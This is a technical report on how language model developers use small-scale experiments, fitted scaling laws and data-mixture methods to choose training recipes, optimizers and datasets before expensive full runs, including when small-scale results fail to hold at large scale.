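Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, which together used about 42% as much compute as the main run. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used a far smaller share of their R&D compute on final runs than Hugging Face did, but their figures cover all their research, while Hugging Face's cover one small model with a conventional architecture. A team attempting something newer should probably budget more compute for tests, as Hugging Face advises.

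### How far other developers extrapolate

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss was an early public success. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the same formula as Reflection's, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the full run began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction closely matched GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast or tell how much compute it took.

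OpenAI's successful forecast shows that the loss of one recipe was predictable, but not that OpenAI had chosen the best recipe, since a mediocre one can follow its curve just as closely. The same limitation applies to Beam, whose pretraining also matched its forecast. To check the choice of recipe, a developer would have to train some rejected recipes at a much larger size.

Later reports disclose more about the test runs. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes how OLMo researchers used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the performance of the open OLMo 2 models at 7 and 13 billion. Training the small models took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs in total, or about 1% of the combined compute of the two larger runs, as estimated by 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens).

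*MiniCPM* (2024) called such experiments a "model wind tunnel", after the testing of aircraft designs. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) uses the same name for the ladder used to develop Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to 1 trillion parameters. The ladder has five models of 500 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted formulas set the learning rate, batch size and number of tokens for each. Together the five runs take 35% of the compute of a traditional ablation, such as training Ling-mini-2.0, the family's smallest model, on 400 billion tokens. They also show the trend across model sizes, which a test at one size cannot. The Ling team extrapolated the findings to 100 times as much compute.

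The Ling ladder predicts final loss to within 0.01. An error of 0.01 corresponds to about 7% of compute under the earlier formula, with a reducible loss of 1.0 and an exponent of −0.154. This is larger than Beam's 5% noise threshold. Comparisons between two recipes may be more accurate than the individual forecasts, since part of the error probably affects both in the same way.

Some other developers disclose mainly the final recipe and a few tests. Hugging Face collected published settings, such as learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of training tokens, for models including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It also notes that Kimi K2's developers ran some ablations on a model with 0.5 billion active parameters, compared with 32 billion in the final model. *Olmo 3* (2025) releases much more, including the data and models from intermediate stages as well as the finished model, so outsiders can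 study how it developed.

### A ladder for reinforcement learning

RL needs a different curve, because a model's success rate on a set of tasks cannot rise above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. A change can therefore raise the ceiling, speed up progress towards it, or both.

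The researchers used more than 400,000 chip-hours to develop a recipe called ScaleRL. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and varied the length of training instead of the size of the model.

The researchers first tested individual choices for 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that point. They then combined the best ones into ScaleRL and ran leave-one-out tests of 16,000 chip-hours, returning one choice to its original setting in each test. For each run, they fitted a curve to the first 8,000 chip-hours and checked it against the rest. Finally, they trained ScaleRL for 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

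Three separate runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, which helped the researchers judge whether other differences might be noise. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the first stage. In the leave-one-out tests on the same model, it made little difference, apparently because other parts of ScaleRL already prevented the problem it solved. Khatri and colleagues kept it anyway, and it did help in a test on a larger mixture-of-experts model.

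In these RL experiments, some choices that looked worse in short runs did better in longer ones. Using larger batches and letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 both slowed early progress but led to a higher performance ceiling. Rejecting every change that hurt at small scale would have ruled out both, although in Hugging Face's pretraining experience such changes can be ruled out confidently.

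The forecasts in ScaleRL extrapolate much less than those in pretraining. They extend a run to two or three times its length, whereas Beam's full run used about 15 times as much compute as its largest test, and GPT-4's used at least 10,000 times as much. A developer must also complete half of an RL run before forecasting the other half. This helps in deciding whether to continue a run, but it saves much less compute when choosing which run to start.

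### What the reports leave out

Published reports contain little evidence about individual changes. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and counted 73 claims of something new in the architecture or training:

| Evidence for the claimed novelty | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with and without the change, with size, data and tokens held fixed | 19 | 26% |
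| Comparison in which other things also changed | 20 | 27% |
| No comparison | 34 | 47% |

Only 4 of the 40 reports mention more than one training run or give the variation between runs, and all 4 date from before 2024. Just one gives its data mixture, number of tokens and compute together. Language models coded the reports and no human has checked all of their work, so the exact counts may be wrong. Developers may also have run tests they didn't report.

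Rejected ideas are the most important omission. Hugging Face remarks that reports on finished models show only what worked. This makes it hard to estimate how often a promising change fails, which a developer needs to know for the calculations in the previous section. Studies that test many ideas under the same conditions suggest that failure is common. Türkoğlu cites two of them. Narang and colleagues (2021) tried many proposed changes to the standard language model architecture and found that most did not help, and a 2026 follow-up found the same at 1 to 3 billion parameters. A developer that took its success rate from published reports would therefore be far too optimistic.

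Lists of failures would save other teams from repeating the tests, but that is also a reason for companies to keep them secret. A failure might be due to a bug or a poorly tuned learning rate, so a list would need details of each test to be of much use.

### Who decides what goes into the full run

People still have to choose among the changes that a ladder can rank. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, draws on his own projects and off-the-record conversations with leaders of AI laboratories. Pretraining teams have a few large runs a year, so every improvement has to be ready for one of them. Lambert thinks companies can easily enlarge the teams that collect data and build evaluations, but that enlarging the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data seems impossible.

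Post-training, which includes RL, is more flexible because its runs take less compute and teams can add improvements continuously. For Tülu 3, an open post-training project, about 80% of experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and about 19% used one with 70 billion. Only a handful used the largest, which had 405 billion. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved models, and Lambert reports that results carried over well from the smaller models to the larger ones.

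He also describes how organisations make bad choices despite good experiments. Managers may insist on including something from every researcher, or teams may push their own work into the model to protect their position. Senior leaders sometimes order a technical change without experimental support. These changes sometimes work, because many techniques do, and that can make the habit harder to break. A fixed acceptance rule, such as Reflection's, makes it easier to refuse these demands, because everyone can see whether a proposal met the same standard as the others.

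## When a small-scale result holds at large scale

A scaling ladder can guide the choice between two recipes only if the better one on the small rungs is also the better one in the full run. Let L_A(s) be the loss that recipe A reaches at scale s, averaged over many random seeds. Going from a small scale s to a large scale S preserves the rank of recipes A and B if these two differences have the same sign:

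L_A(s) − L_B(s) and L_A(S) − L_B(S)

A rank reversal occurs when the recipe that does better in the small experiment does worse in the large one. A developer that trusts the small experiment will then choose the worse recipe. Decision accuracy is the share of recipe pairs that the small experiment ranks in the same order as the large one. It can be high even when forecasts of the loss are poor, as long as the errors affect all recipes in a similar way.

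### Two loss curves that cross

AdamW, for years the standard optimizer, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, a newer one, treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared 11 optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They fitted these scaling laws to their results:

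AdamW: L = 1.7324 + 21.43/N^0.1555 + 276.4/D^0.2804

Muon: L = 1.8063 + 32.75/N^0.1864 + 59.02/D^0.2074

With 20 tokens per parameter, the formulas give the following losses. The last two rows are extrapolations.

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | Muon's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 million | 3.539 | 3.471 | 0.068 |
| 520 million | 3.107 | 3.077 | 0.030 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.902 | 2.886 | 0.016 |
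| 5 billion | 2.625 | 2.625 | 0.000 |
| 7 billion | 2.571 | 2.573 | −0.002 |

The curves cross at about 5 billion parameters, and at 70 billion AdamW's loss would be 0.014 lower. But the fits have typical errors of 0.003 and 0.005, so the forecast for 7 billion is effectively a tie. For much larger models, the forecast depends mostly on the first number in each formula, the irreducible loss, which is 0.074 higher for Muon. It is hard to estimate this number from small runs because their losses are all far above it. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that estimates of it varied greatly between samples of runs, even when the fitted curves agreed closely near the data.

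### What causes reversals

Many reversals start with an unfair small test. Wen and colleagues doubled the training speed of a widely used baseline, the GPT-3 recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, by tuning only the learning rate. That gain is as large as those the inventors of several new optimizers had reported. Copying settings from one optimizer to another is also unfair, because the best values can differ. The best weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters towards zero) was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. If a developer tunes only the new option, its lead may disappear once someone tunes the baseline for the full run.

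A real gain can also shrink as models grow. In the same study, the best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking of optimizers also depended on the amount of data. Muon was best at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. Beam's full run used about 1,000 tokens per parameter, so a team relying on a test at 20 could easily have picked the wrong optimizer for it.

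Noise can put two recipes in the wrong order even when their true order doesn't change with scale. Suppose one recipe's loss is lower by 0.005 on average, and the loss of a single run varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005. If each recipe is run once, the worse one will have the lower loss 24% of the time. Averaging four runs of each would cut that to 8%.

Some abilities are too weak in small models to measure. If a task has ten steps and all of them must be right, a small model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of the problems, and one with a better recipe and 65% accuracy per step solves 1.3%. On a test of 200 problems, the first would solve about one and the second about three. In larger models with 90% and 93% accuracy per step, the scores would be 35% and 48%. The small test would probably miss a difference that matters a great deal in larger models.

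Finally, some faults appear only in large or long runs. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step would affect 1% of tests that last 10,000 steps. Beam's pretraining took roughly 470,000 steps at about 50 million tokens each, and the same fault would affect 38% of runs that long. MiniMax's *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025) describes serious numerical precision problems that the company encountered only during RL training of its earlier model M1. In Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues' *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a numerical fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run visibly raised the training loss only after 90% of training, so a short test of the same model would have looked normal.

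### The winner's curse

The best of many noisy results is, on average, an overestimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose a developer tests 20 changes on a small model. Their true effects on compute efficiency average zero, with a standard deviation of 3%, and each measurement adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4%. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 5%, because 3² + 4² = 5². The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the change with the best measured result will appear to save about 9.3%. But true differences account for only 9/25 of the variance, so that change's true saving averages 3.4%.

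If 100 changes were tested instead of 20, the winner would appear to save 12.5% but would really save 4.5%. Testing more ideas still helps, but the exaggeration grows from 6 percentage points to 8. Running each of the 20 tests four times would halve the random error. The winner would then appear to save 6.7% and really save 4.7%, so both the choice and the estimate would improve.

The winner's curse is easy to mistake for a gain that shrinks with size. If the developer tests the winning change on the next rung, its measured saving will probably drop from 9% to about 3%, even if its true effect is the same at every size. To find out whether the gain shrinks, the developer should rerun the change on the smaller rung and compare that result, instead of the original 9%, with the result from the larger rung.

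### What hyperparameter transfer fixes

A fair comparison requires good settings for both recipes at every size, but tuning a very large model by trial and error is too expensive. In hyperparameter transfer, engineers tune a small model and use a formula to convert its settings for a larger one. The best-known method is the maximal update parametrization (muP), which Yang and colleagues developed.

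With muP, each training step should change a layer's outputs by about the same amount in a wide model as in a narrow one. Each output is a weighted sum of d inputs, where d is the layer's width. A step of an optimizer like AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. The output therefore changes by about η × d, so the learning rate must be proportional to 1/d to keep this change the same at every width. If 0.008 works best at a width of 512, the rule gives 0.001 at a width of 4,096. muP also uses smaller starting weights for wider layers.

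Other optimizers need different formulas. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived them for Muon, Soap and several more in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. Muon's learning rate should depend on the ratio of a layer's number of outputs to its number of inputs, so it stays the same if both double. They argue that several large studies of Muon used incorrect rules. Such a mistake can hide a large saving in compute even if it raises the loss only slightly.

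The theory behind muP describes infinitely wide layers, and Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate for some optimizers still drifted at realistic widths. Depth, weight decay and the length of training need separate rules. Even a perfect transfer of settings would only make the comparison fair. A real gain could still shrink with size, and the comparison still couldn't reveal an ability that small models lack.

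### Did Muon's advantage really fade?

Qiu and colleagues suspected that Muon's gains had faded because the larger models had poor settings. When they used muP and reduced weight decay in proportion to width, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the gain quickly vanished. Wen and colleagues had tuned their models much more thoroughly than most researchers do, but at 1.2 billion parameters they took the settings from a fitted formula. They describe fully checking those settings only for AdamW.

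*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) then presented a way to keep the gain. The method, Hyperball, replaces weight decay by fixing the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need 20 to 30% more training data to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match ordinary Muon. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The 0.04 is imprecise because it comes from a single pair of runs with hand-picked settings. The curves fitted in 2025 had predicted that ordinary Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at almost this size and amount of data. A developer that gave up on Muon because the curves crossed would have missed a gain that a fairly simple modification could recover.

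Large developers still use Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Adoption is only weak evidence of a gain, since companies rarely train the same large model twice to compare optimizers.

The answer also depends on whether the developer wants to save data or training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when both had equal training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its lead per training step at every size, but its steps were slower, which cancelled some or all of the gain in training time.

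Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, can reverse the order again. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that AdamW gave better models after fine-tuning once pretraining had used enough data. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. For developers that fine-tune every model before release, this reversal is a more serious concern than the crossing curves, because a tuning formula that protects pretraining loss may do nothing to prevent it.

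### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

Attention is the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this, and MiniMax combined the two kinds in MiniMax-Text-01. In small-scale tests, the hybrid did as well as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts.

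MiniMax developed new small-scale measures of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But the company did not know whether those measures would still predict performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses. It chose full attention for M2, which has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active.

The company also tried sliding-window attention, in which some layers let each token see only the text shortly before it. MiniMax (2026), in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, gives results for models of M2's size:

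| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Word extraction, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Word extraction, 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |

The weakness here depended on text length, so even a full-size model would have passed if MiniMax had tested it only on short texts. A ladder can therefore mislead because of what its tests measure, as well as because its models are small. MiniMax rejected these designs but not more efficient attention in general. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the company's next model would use another kind.

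### How reliable are the fitted curves?

A bad scaling law has misdirected some very large runs. The 2020 law by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a model ten times larger needed only about 5.5 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it needed about ten times as much. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, developers who followed the earlier rule undertrained models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. The previous section's estimate implies that, at PaLM's size, using the 2022 rule would have been equivalent to having about 4 times as much compute.

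*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reports that later researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as the learning-rate schedule, other hyperparameters and which parameters to count. Of the 51 scaling papers it surveyed, only 28 described how they fitted their curves, and only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Readers often can't tell whether a different but equally reasonable procedure would have given a different forecast.

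*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that including losses from partway through each run greatly improves the fit. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), it also recommends using models close in size to the target, though several small models can be better than one large one because results vary between seeds. Losses from partway through a run are much less useful for ranking recipes. Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers' loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so they recommend comparing only finished runs.

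Even with the data and the formula fixed, several curves may fit equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted a standard five-constant law to each of four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of this spread came from software that had not found the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

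Predicting task performance is even harder. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Lower loss does not guarantee better scores either. In Wen and colleagues' longest runs at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon still reduced loss faster than AdamW, but its average benchmark score was 66.98, against 67.15 for AdamW. *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that models with equal loss have similar capabilities if their pretraining data is the same. This helps when comparing architectures trained on the same data, but not when comparing datasets, whose ranking can also change with scale.

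### The dispute over small experiments

Optimists think that when small-scale results fail to hold at large scale, the cause is usually careless experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, models with 4 to 34 million parameters showed no scaling law when the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of random settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Thorough tuning takes relatively little compute at these sizes, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

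The same researchers tested their approach on a question that took the field years to settle: where to put normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a suitable range. The original design put them after each main block of computation (post-norm), and later designs put them before it (pre-norm). The researchers tried 128 to 512 combinations of settings at each model size and found that pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better up to 134 million parameters, which agrees with modern practice. Bergsma and colleagues found that when they scaled the settings correctly, the loss curves of models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters had almost the same shape.

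Sceptics can reply that the researchers already knew the answer about normalization. Their extrapolation was also ambiguous, because post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design was assumed to have its own irreducible loss, but not if both were assumed to share one. A developer with a new idea would not know which assumption to make. MiniMax's experience is even harder for the optimists to explain, because none of its tests measured the weakness, so better tuning would not have revealed it.

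The evidence suggests that a small-scale result will hold at large scale when both recipes use the same data, the goal is lower pretraining loss and the full run is not much larger than the tests. The laws in *Small-Scale Experiments* held for a model about eight times larger than any used to fit them, and Beam was only about four times larger than its largest test model. Small-scale results are less reliable when a change may affect long texts, reasoning or later training. Before adopting such a change, a developer should test it near full size on the tasks the model is meant to do, even if every smaller model has passed.

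## Choosing the data mixture with small models

A pretraining corpus usually combines several sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. The developer has to choose each source's weight, its share of the training tokens, before the full run begins. There are far too many combinations to try. If weights vary in steps of 5%, three sources allow 231 mixtures and 17 sources allow about 7 billion.

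The choice of mixture makes a large difference to a model's performance. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters each on different mixtures of the same 17 sources. Their scores on Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%.

### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, give more weight to the sources from which a model still has most to learn. Raw loss is a poor guide to this, because some text is hard to predict however long a model trains on it. DoReMi therefore compares two small models:

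1. Train a reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size. At each step, measure its excess loss on each source, which is how much higher its loss is than the reference model's. Tokens that the proxy predicts better count as zero.
3. Multiply each source's weight by e^(excess loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Average the weights over all the steps and use the result for the large model.

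If two sources both have a weight of 0.5 and their excess losses are 0.3 and 0.1, one step changes the weights to about 0.55 and 0.45. The weights also determine how much each source affects the proxy's training, so the proxy improves fastest on the sources where its excess loss is highest.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to set the data weights for one with 8 billion. The two small runs took 8% as much compute as the large one. On the Pile, a public corpus with 22 sources, the large model needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match the accuracy of a model trained with the default weights. The share of general web text (Pile-CC) rose from 11% to 61%, and that of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. However, a small model with 1 billion parameters gave the largest increase to a different web source, so the weights depend on the size of the small model.

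### RegMix

Liu and colleagues replaced the single proxy run with 512 tiny ones. Each run trained a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, using a different random mixture. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the loss from the mixture weights, and used it to search for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Predicting the loss of a million mixtures takes less than 10 seconds on an ordinary processor. For the large model, they averaged the 100 best mixtures, which makes the choice less sensitive to errors in the regression.

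The 512 small runs together took about 2% as much compute as one run of the 1-billion-parameter model. The method assumes that mixtures keep the same rank at every scale. To check this, Liu and colleagues compared the predicted ranking with the actual one for the 64 larger models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.97 with a regression built from decision trees and 0.88 with a linear one.

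The benefit on benchmarks was smaller than one would expect from these correlations. The RegMix mixture averaged 47.3, against 45.1 for the Pile's hand-chosen weights and 46.8 for DoReMi's. But training on Pile-CC alone also gave 46.8. On this corpus, most of the improvement came from using more web text, and the remaining half point could be partly due to chance.

### A worked example with three sources

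Suppose a developer trains six small models on web text, code and science, and measures their average loss on text like that of the intended uses. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Web | Code | Science | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.60 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.76 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.84 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.28 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 3.32 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.60 |

A linear formula would be useless here, because its lowest value is always at 100% of a single source. The formula also needs terms for pairs of sources. Writing w, c and s for the three weights, the one that fits these results is

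loss = 3.60w + 3.76c + 3.84s − 1.6wc − 1.6ws − 0.8cs

The first three constants are the losses of the unmixed sources. The web-and-code model has a loss of 3.28, which is 0.40 below the average of the web-only and code-only losses. Since w × c is 0.25 in that run, the constant for the pair is −0.40/0.25 = −1.6.

The lowest predicted loss is 3.248, at 50% web, 30% code and 20% science, a mixture that none of the six runs used. The next step would be to train a small model on this mixture to check the prediction. The predicted loss is almost flat near the minimum, and moving 5 percentage points from web to code adds only 0.004. Random variation between runs could therefore easily shift the apparent optimum by 5 percentage points.

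Fitting six constants takes at least six runs, and with only six, no results are left over to check the fit. With 17 sources, the same kind of formula would have 153 constants. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that statisticians already have methods for designing such experiments, since choosing a data mixture is mathematically the same problem as choosing the proportions of any blend.

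### Data mixing laws

Ye and colleagues proposed a formula with a fixed shape in 2024, which they called a data mixing law. For the loss on one kind of text, it is

L = c + k × e^(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … + tₙrₙ)

where r₁ to rₙ are the weights of the sources, and c, k and the t's are fitted constants. A negative t means that more of that source lowers the loss. Suppose t is −2 for code and 0 for the source that it displaces. Raising code from 10% to 20% then multiplies the second term by e^(−0.2), or 0.82. Another 10 points multiply it by 0.82 again, so each increase in code lowers the loss by less than the one before.

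The fixed shape needs far fewer runs than RegMix, but it can fail if the constants are inaccurate. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) blamed inaccurate constants for the inconsistent results of existing methods, and instead re-estimated the constants throughout training.

The original law also has no term for model size. *BiMix* (2024) added training length by multiplying a function of a source's own weight by a function of the number of steps. This form is simple, but Liu and colleagues found the loss on most sources hard to predict from their own weights alone. A later law by Shukor and colleagues has two versions that include model size. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), the simpler version amounts to assuming that the ranking of mixtures stays the same at every scale, so it cannot predict a rank reversal.

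### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, compared the choices behind many of these methods while developing Olmo 3.

| Method | Parameters in each small model | Number of runs | Type of formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data mixing laws | 70 to 410 million | 20 for 7 sources | Exponential |
| RegMix | 1 million | 512 for 17 sources | Decision trees |
| BiMix | 280 million | 4 | Power law |
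| CLIMB | 350 million | 112 for 21 sources | Decision trees |
| Olmix | 30 million | 3 × (number of sources + 1) | Exponential |

CLIMB trains its small models in rounds and concentrates each round on the most promising mixtures. Olmix found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources, and it would need only 12 runs for the three-source example. It also found that the best formula depends on the number of runs, which helps explain why earlier papers disagreed about which formula to use.

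Olmix disagrees with RegMix about how large the small models need to be. In Olmix, models with 1 million parameters had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures, while those with at least 15 million reached about 0.89 or more. RegMix predicted loss on web text, whereas Olmix predicted performance on 52 tasks, including mathematics and code, so a developer that wants a general-purpose model should probably follow Olmix.

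Data sources also change while a model is being developed. After each change, Olmix can keep the relative weights of the unaffected sources and recompute only the rest. Over five such updates, this gave 95% of the benefit of recomputing all the weights each time, with 74% fewer small runs.

Several newer methods aim for better predictions or lower costs:

- Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RegMix-D*, use the losses from throughout each small run to plan a mixture that changes during training. With 128 small models, a quarter of RegMix's number, their method still did better than RegMix.
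- *FastMix* (2026) adjusts the mixture by gradient descent, and reports cutting the search from hundreds of chip-hours to about one.
- *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in the formula. Its mixtures beat those of other methods in models with up to 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active.
- *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a different formula, whose mixtures gave better predictions of held-out text than those of RegMix, BiMix and two other laws in all four of its settings.

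Each of these papers reports that its own method performs best, usually at about 1 billion active parameters or fewer. None shows how much a developer would gain in a run of Beam's size.

### How often the small model picks the better dataset

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured decision accuracy directly in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 3 seeds for each combination. The recipes differed in their sources, filtering and deduplication. This took about 820,000 chip-hours, roughly three times as many as the main run of SmolLM3, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

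The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and the winner of each pair was the recipe with the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion parameters. Ranking the recipes by their scores at 150 million parameters predicted the winner about 80% of the time. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter run took about 2% as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter run.

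The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes and extrapolating. For the same compute, none made better decisions than ranking at one size. This is surprising, because the curves appeared to cross often, and a ranking at one size can't predict a crossing. Extrapolation can, but its errors probably cancelled out that advantage.

The choice of measurement mattered more. Small models solve few programming problems, so their scores on HumanEval and MBPP, two coding tests, were almost useless for ranking datasets. When the researchers instead measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, decision accuracy on these tests rose to about 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

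### What 80% accuracy means for close options

An accuracy of 80% is an average over easy and hard comparisons. Small experiments will nearly always identify a terrible dataset, but they may do little better than chance at ranking two good ones.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose the true scores of the candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and both the scores and the errors of the small experiment follow a normal distribution. An overall accuracy of 80% then implies the following:

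| True difference between two datasets | Chance of picking the better one |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 60% |
| 1 point | 69% |
| 2 points | 83% |
| 4 points | 97% |

A developer that chose the dataset ranked first of 25 in the small experiment would, on average, get a model 3.2 points better than a typical dataset would give. Choosing the best dataset would give a 3.9-point improvement, so the small experiment captures about 81% of the possible gain, even though it often misses the best dataset. Training the top three candidates at a larger size could recover some of the rest.

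Large models' scores also vary between seeds. In DataDecide, the standard deviation at 1 billion parameters was up to 2 points on most tasks for some recipes. With that much noise, even the average of three runs can't reliably order two datasets that differ by half a point, so some of the 20% may be errors in the 1-billion-parameter ranking rather than in the small models' predictions.

Choosing the worse of two close mixtures costs less, but it can still be expensive in a large run. By the earlier estimate, a difference of 0.01 in loss is worth about 7% of the compute, or $8 million to $39 million in a run costing $120 million to $560 million. When the best mixtures are this close, the developer can choose between them on other grounds, such as licensing or the quality of the code the model writes, or pay for a larger test.

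### Identical settings can be unfair

DataDecide used the same training settings for every dataset at a given size, as most such studies do. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025; ICLR 2026) that this can identify the wrong dataset as best, because engineers tune the settings to their chosen dataset before a full run. The right comparison is therefore between the best results each dataset can give with tuned settings.

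One experiment compared DCLM, a public web dataset, with a version that had more of the repeated text removed, by training a 125-million-parameter model on each. The original gave lower loss and higher benchmark scores at one learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better on both at a slightly higher one. Either learning rate would have been a normal choice.

The reason is visible in a single training step. With learning rate η, the loss on the validation text (text kept out of training to measure progress) changes by approximately

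−η × a + (η²/2) × k

Here a measures how closely the step's direction matches the direction that would improve the validation loss, and k measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and k = 10, while B has a = 0.9 and k = 6. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0087, so A is better. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06, so B is better.

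Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate of about 10^−5 to 10^−6, or 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This makes the k term almost disappear. The resulting models perform poorly, but the developer only needs to rank them.

To test this, the researchers completed more than 20,000 runs with 23 data recipes, and tuned the larger models separately for each recipe. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at normal learning rates and above 0.92 at the reduced rates for all three types of small model. If the results are roughly normally distributed, these correlations correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%. When the developer trained only the few top-ranked recipes at the larger size, ranking them with small models at the normal rate could lead to a final loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe's.

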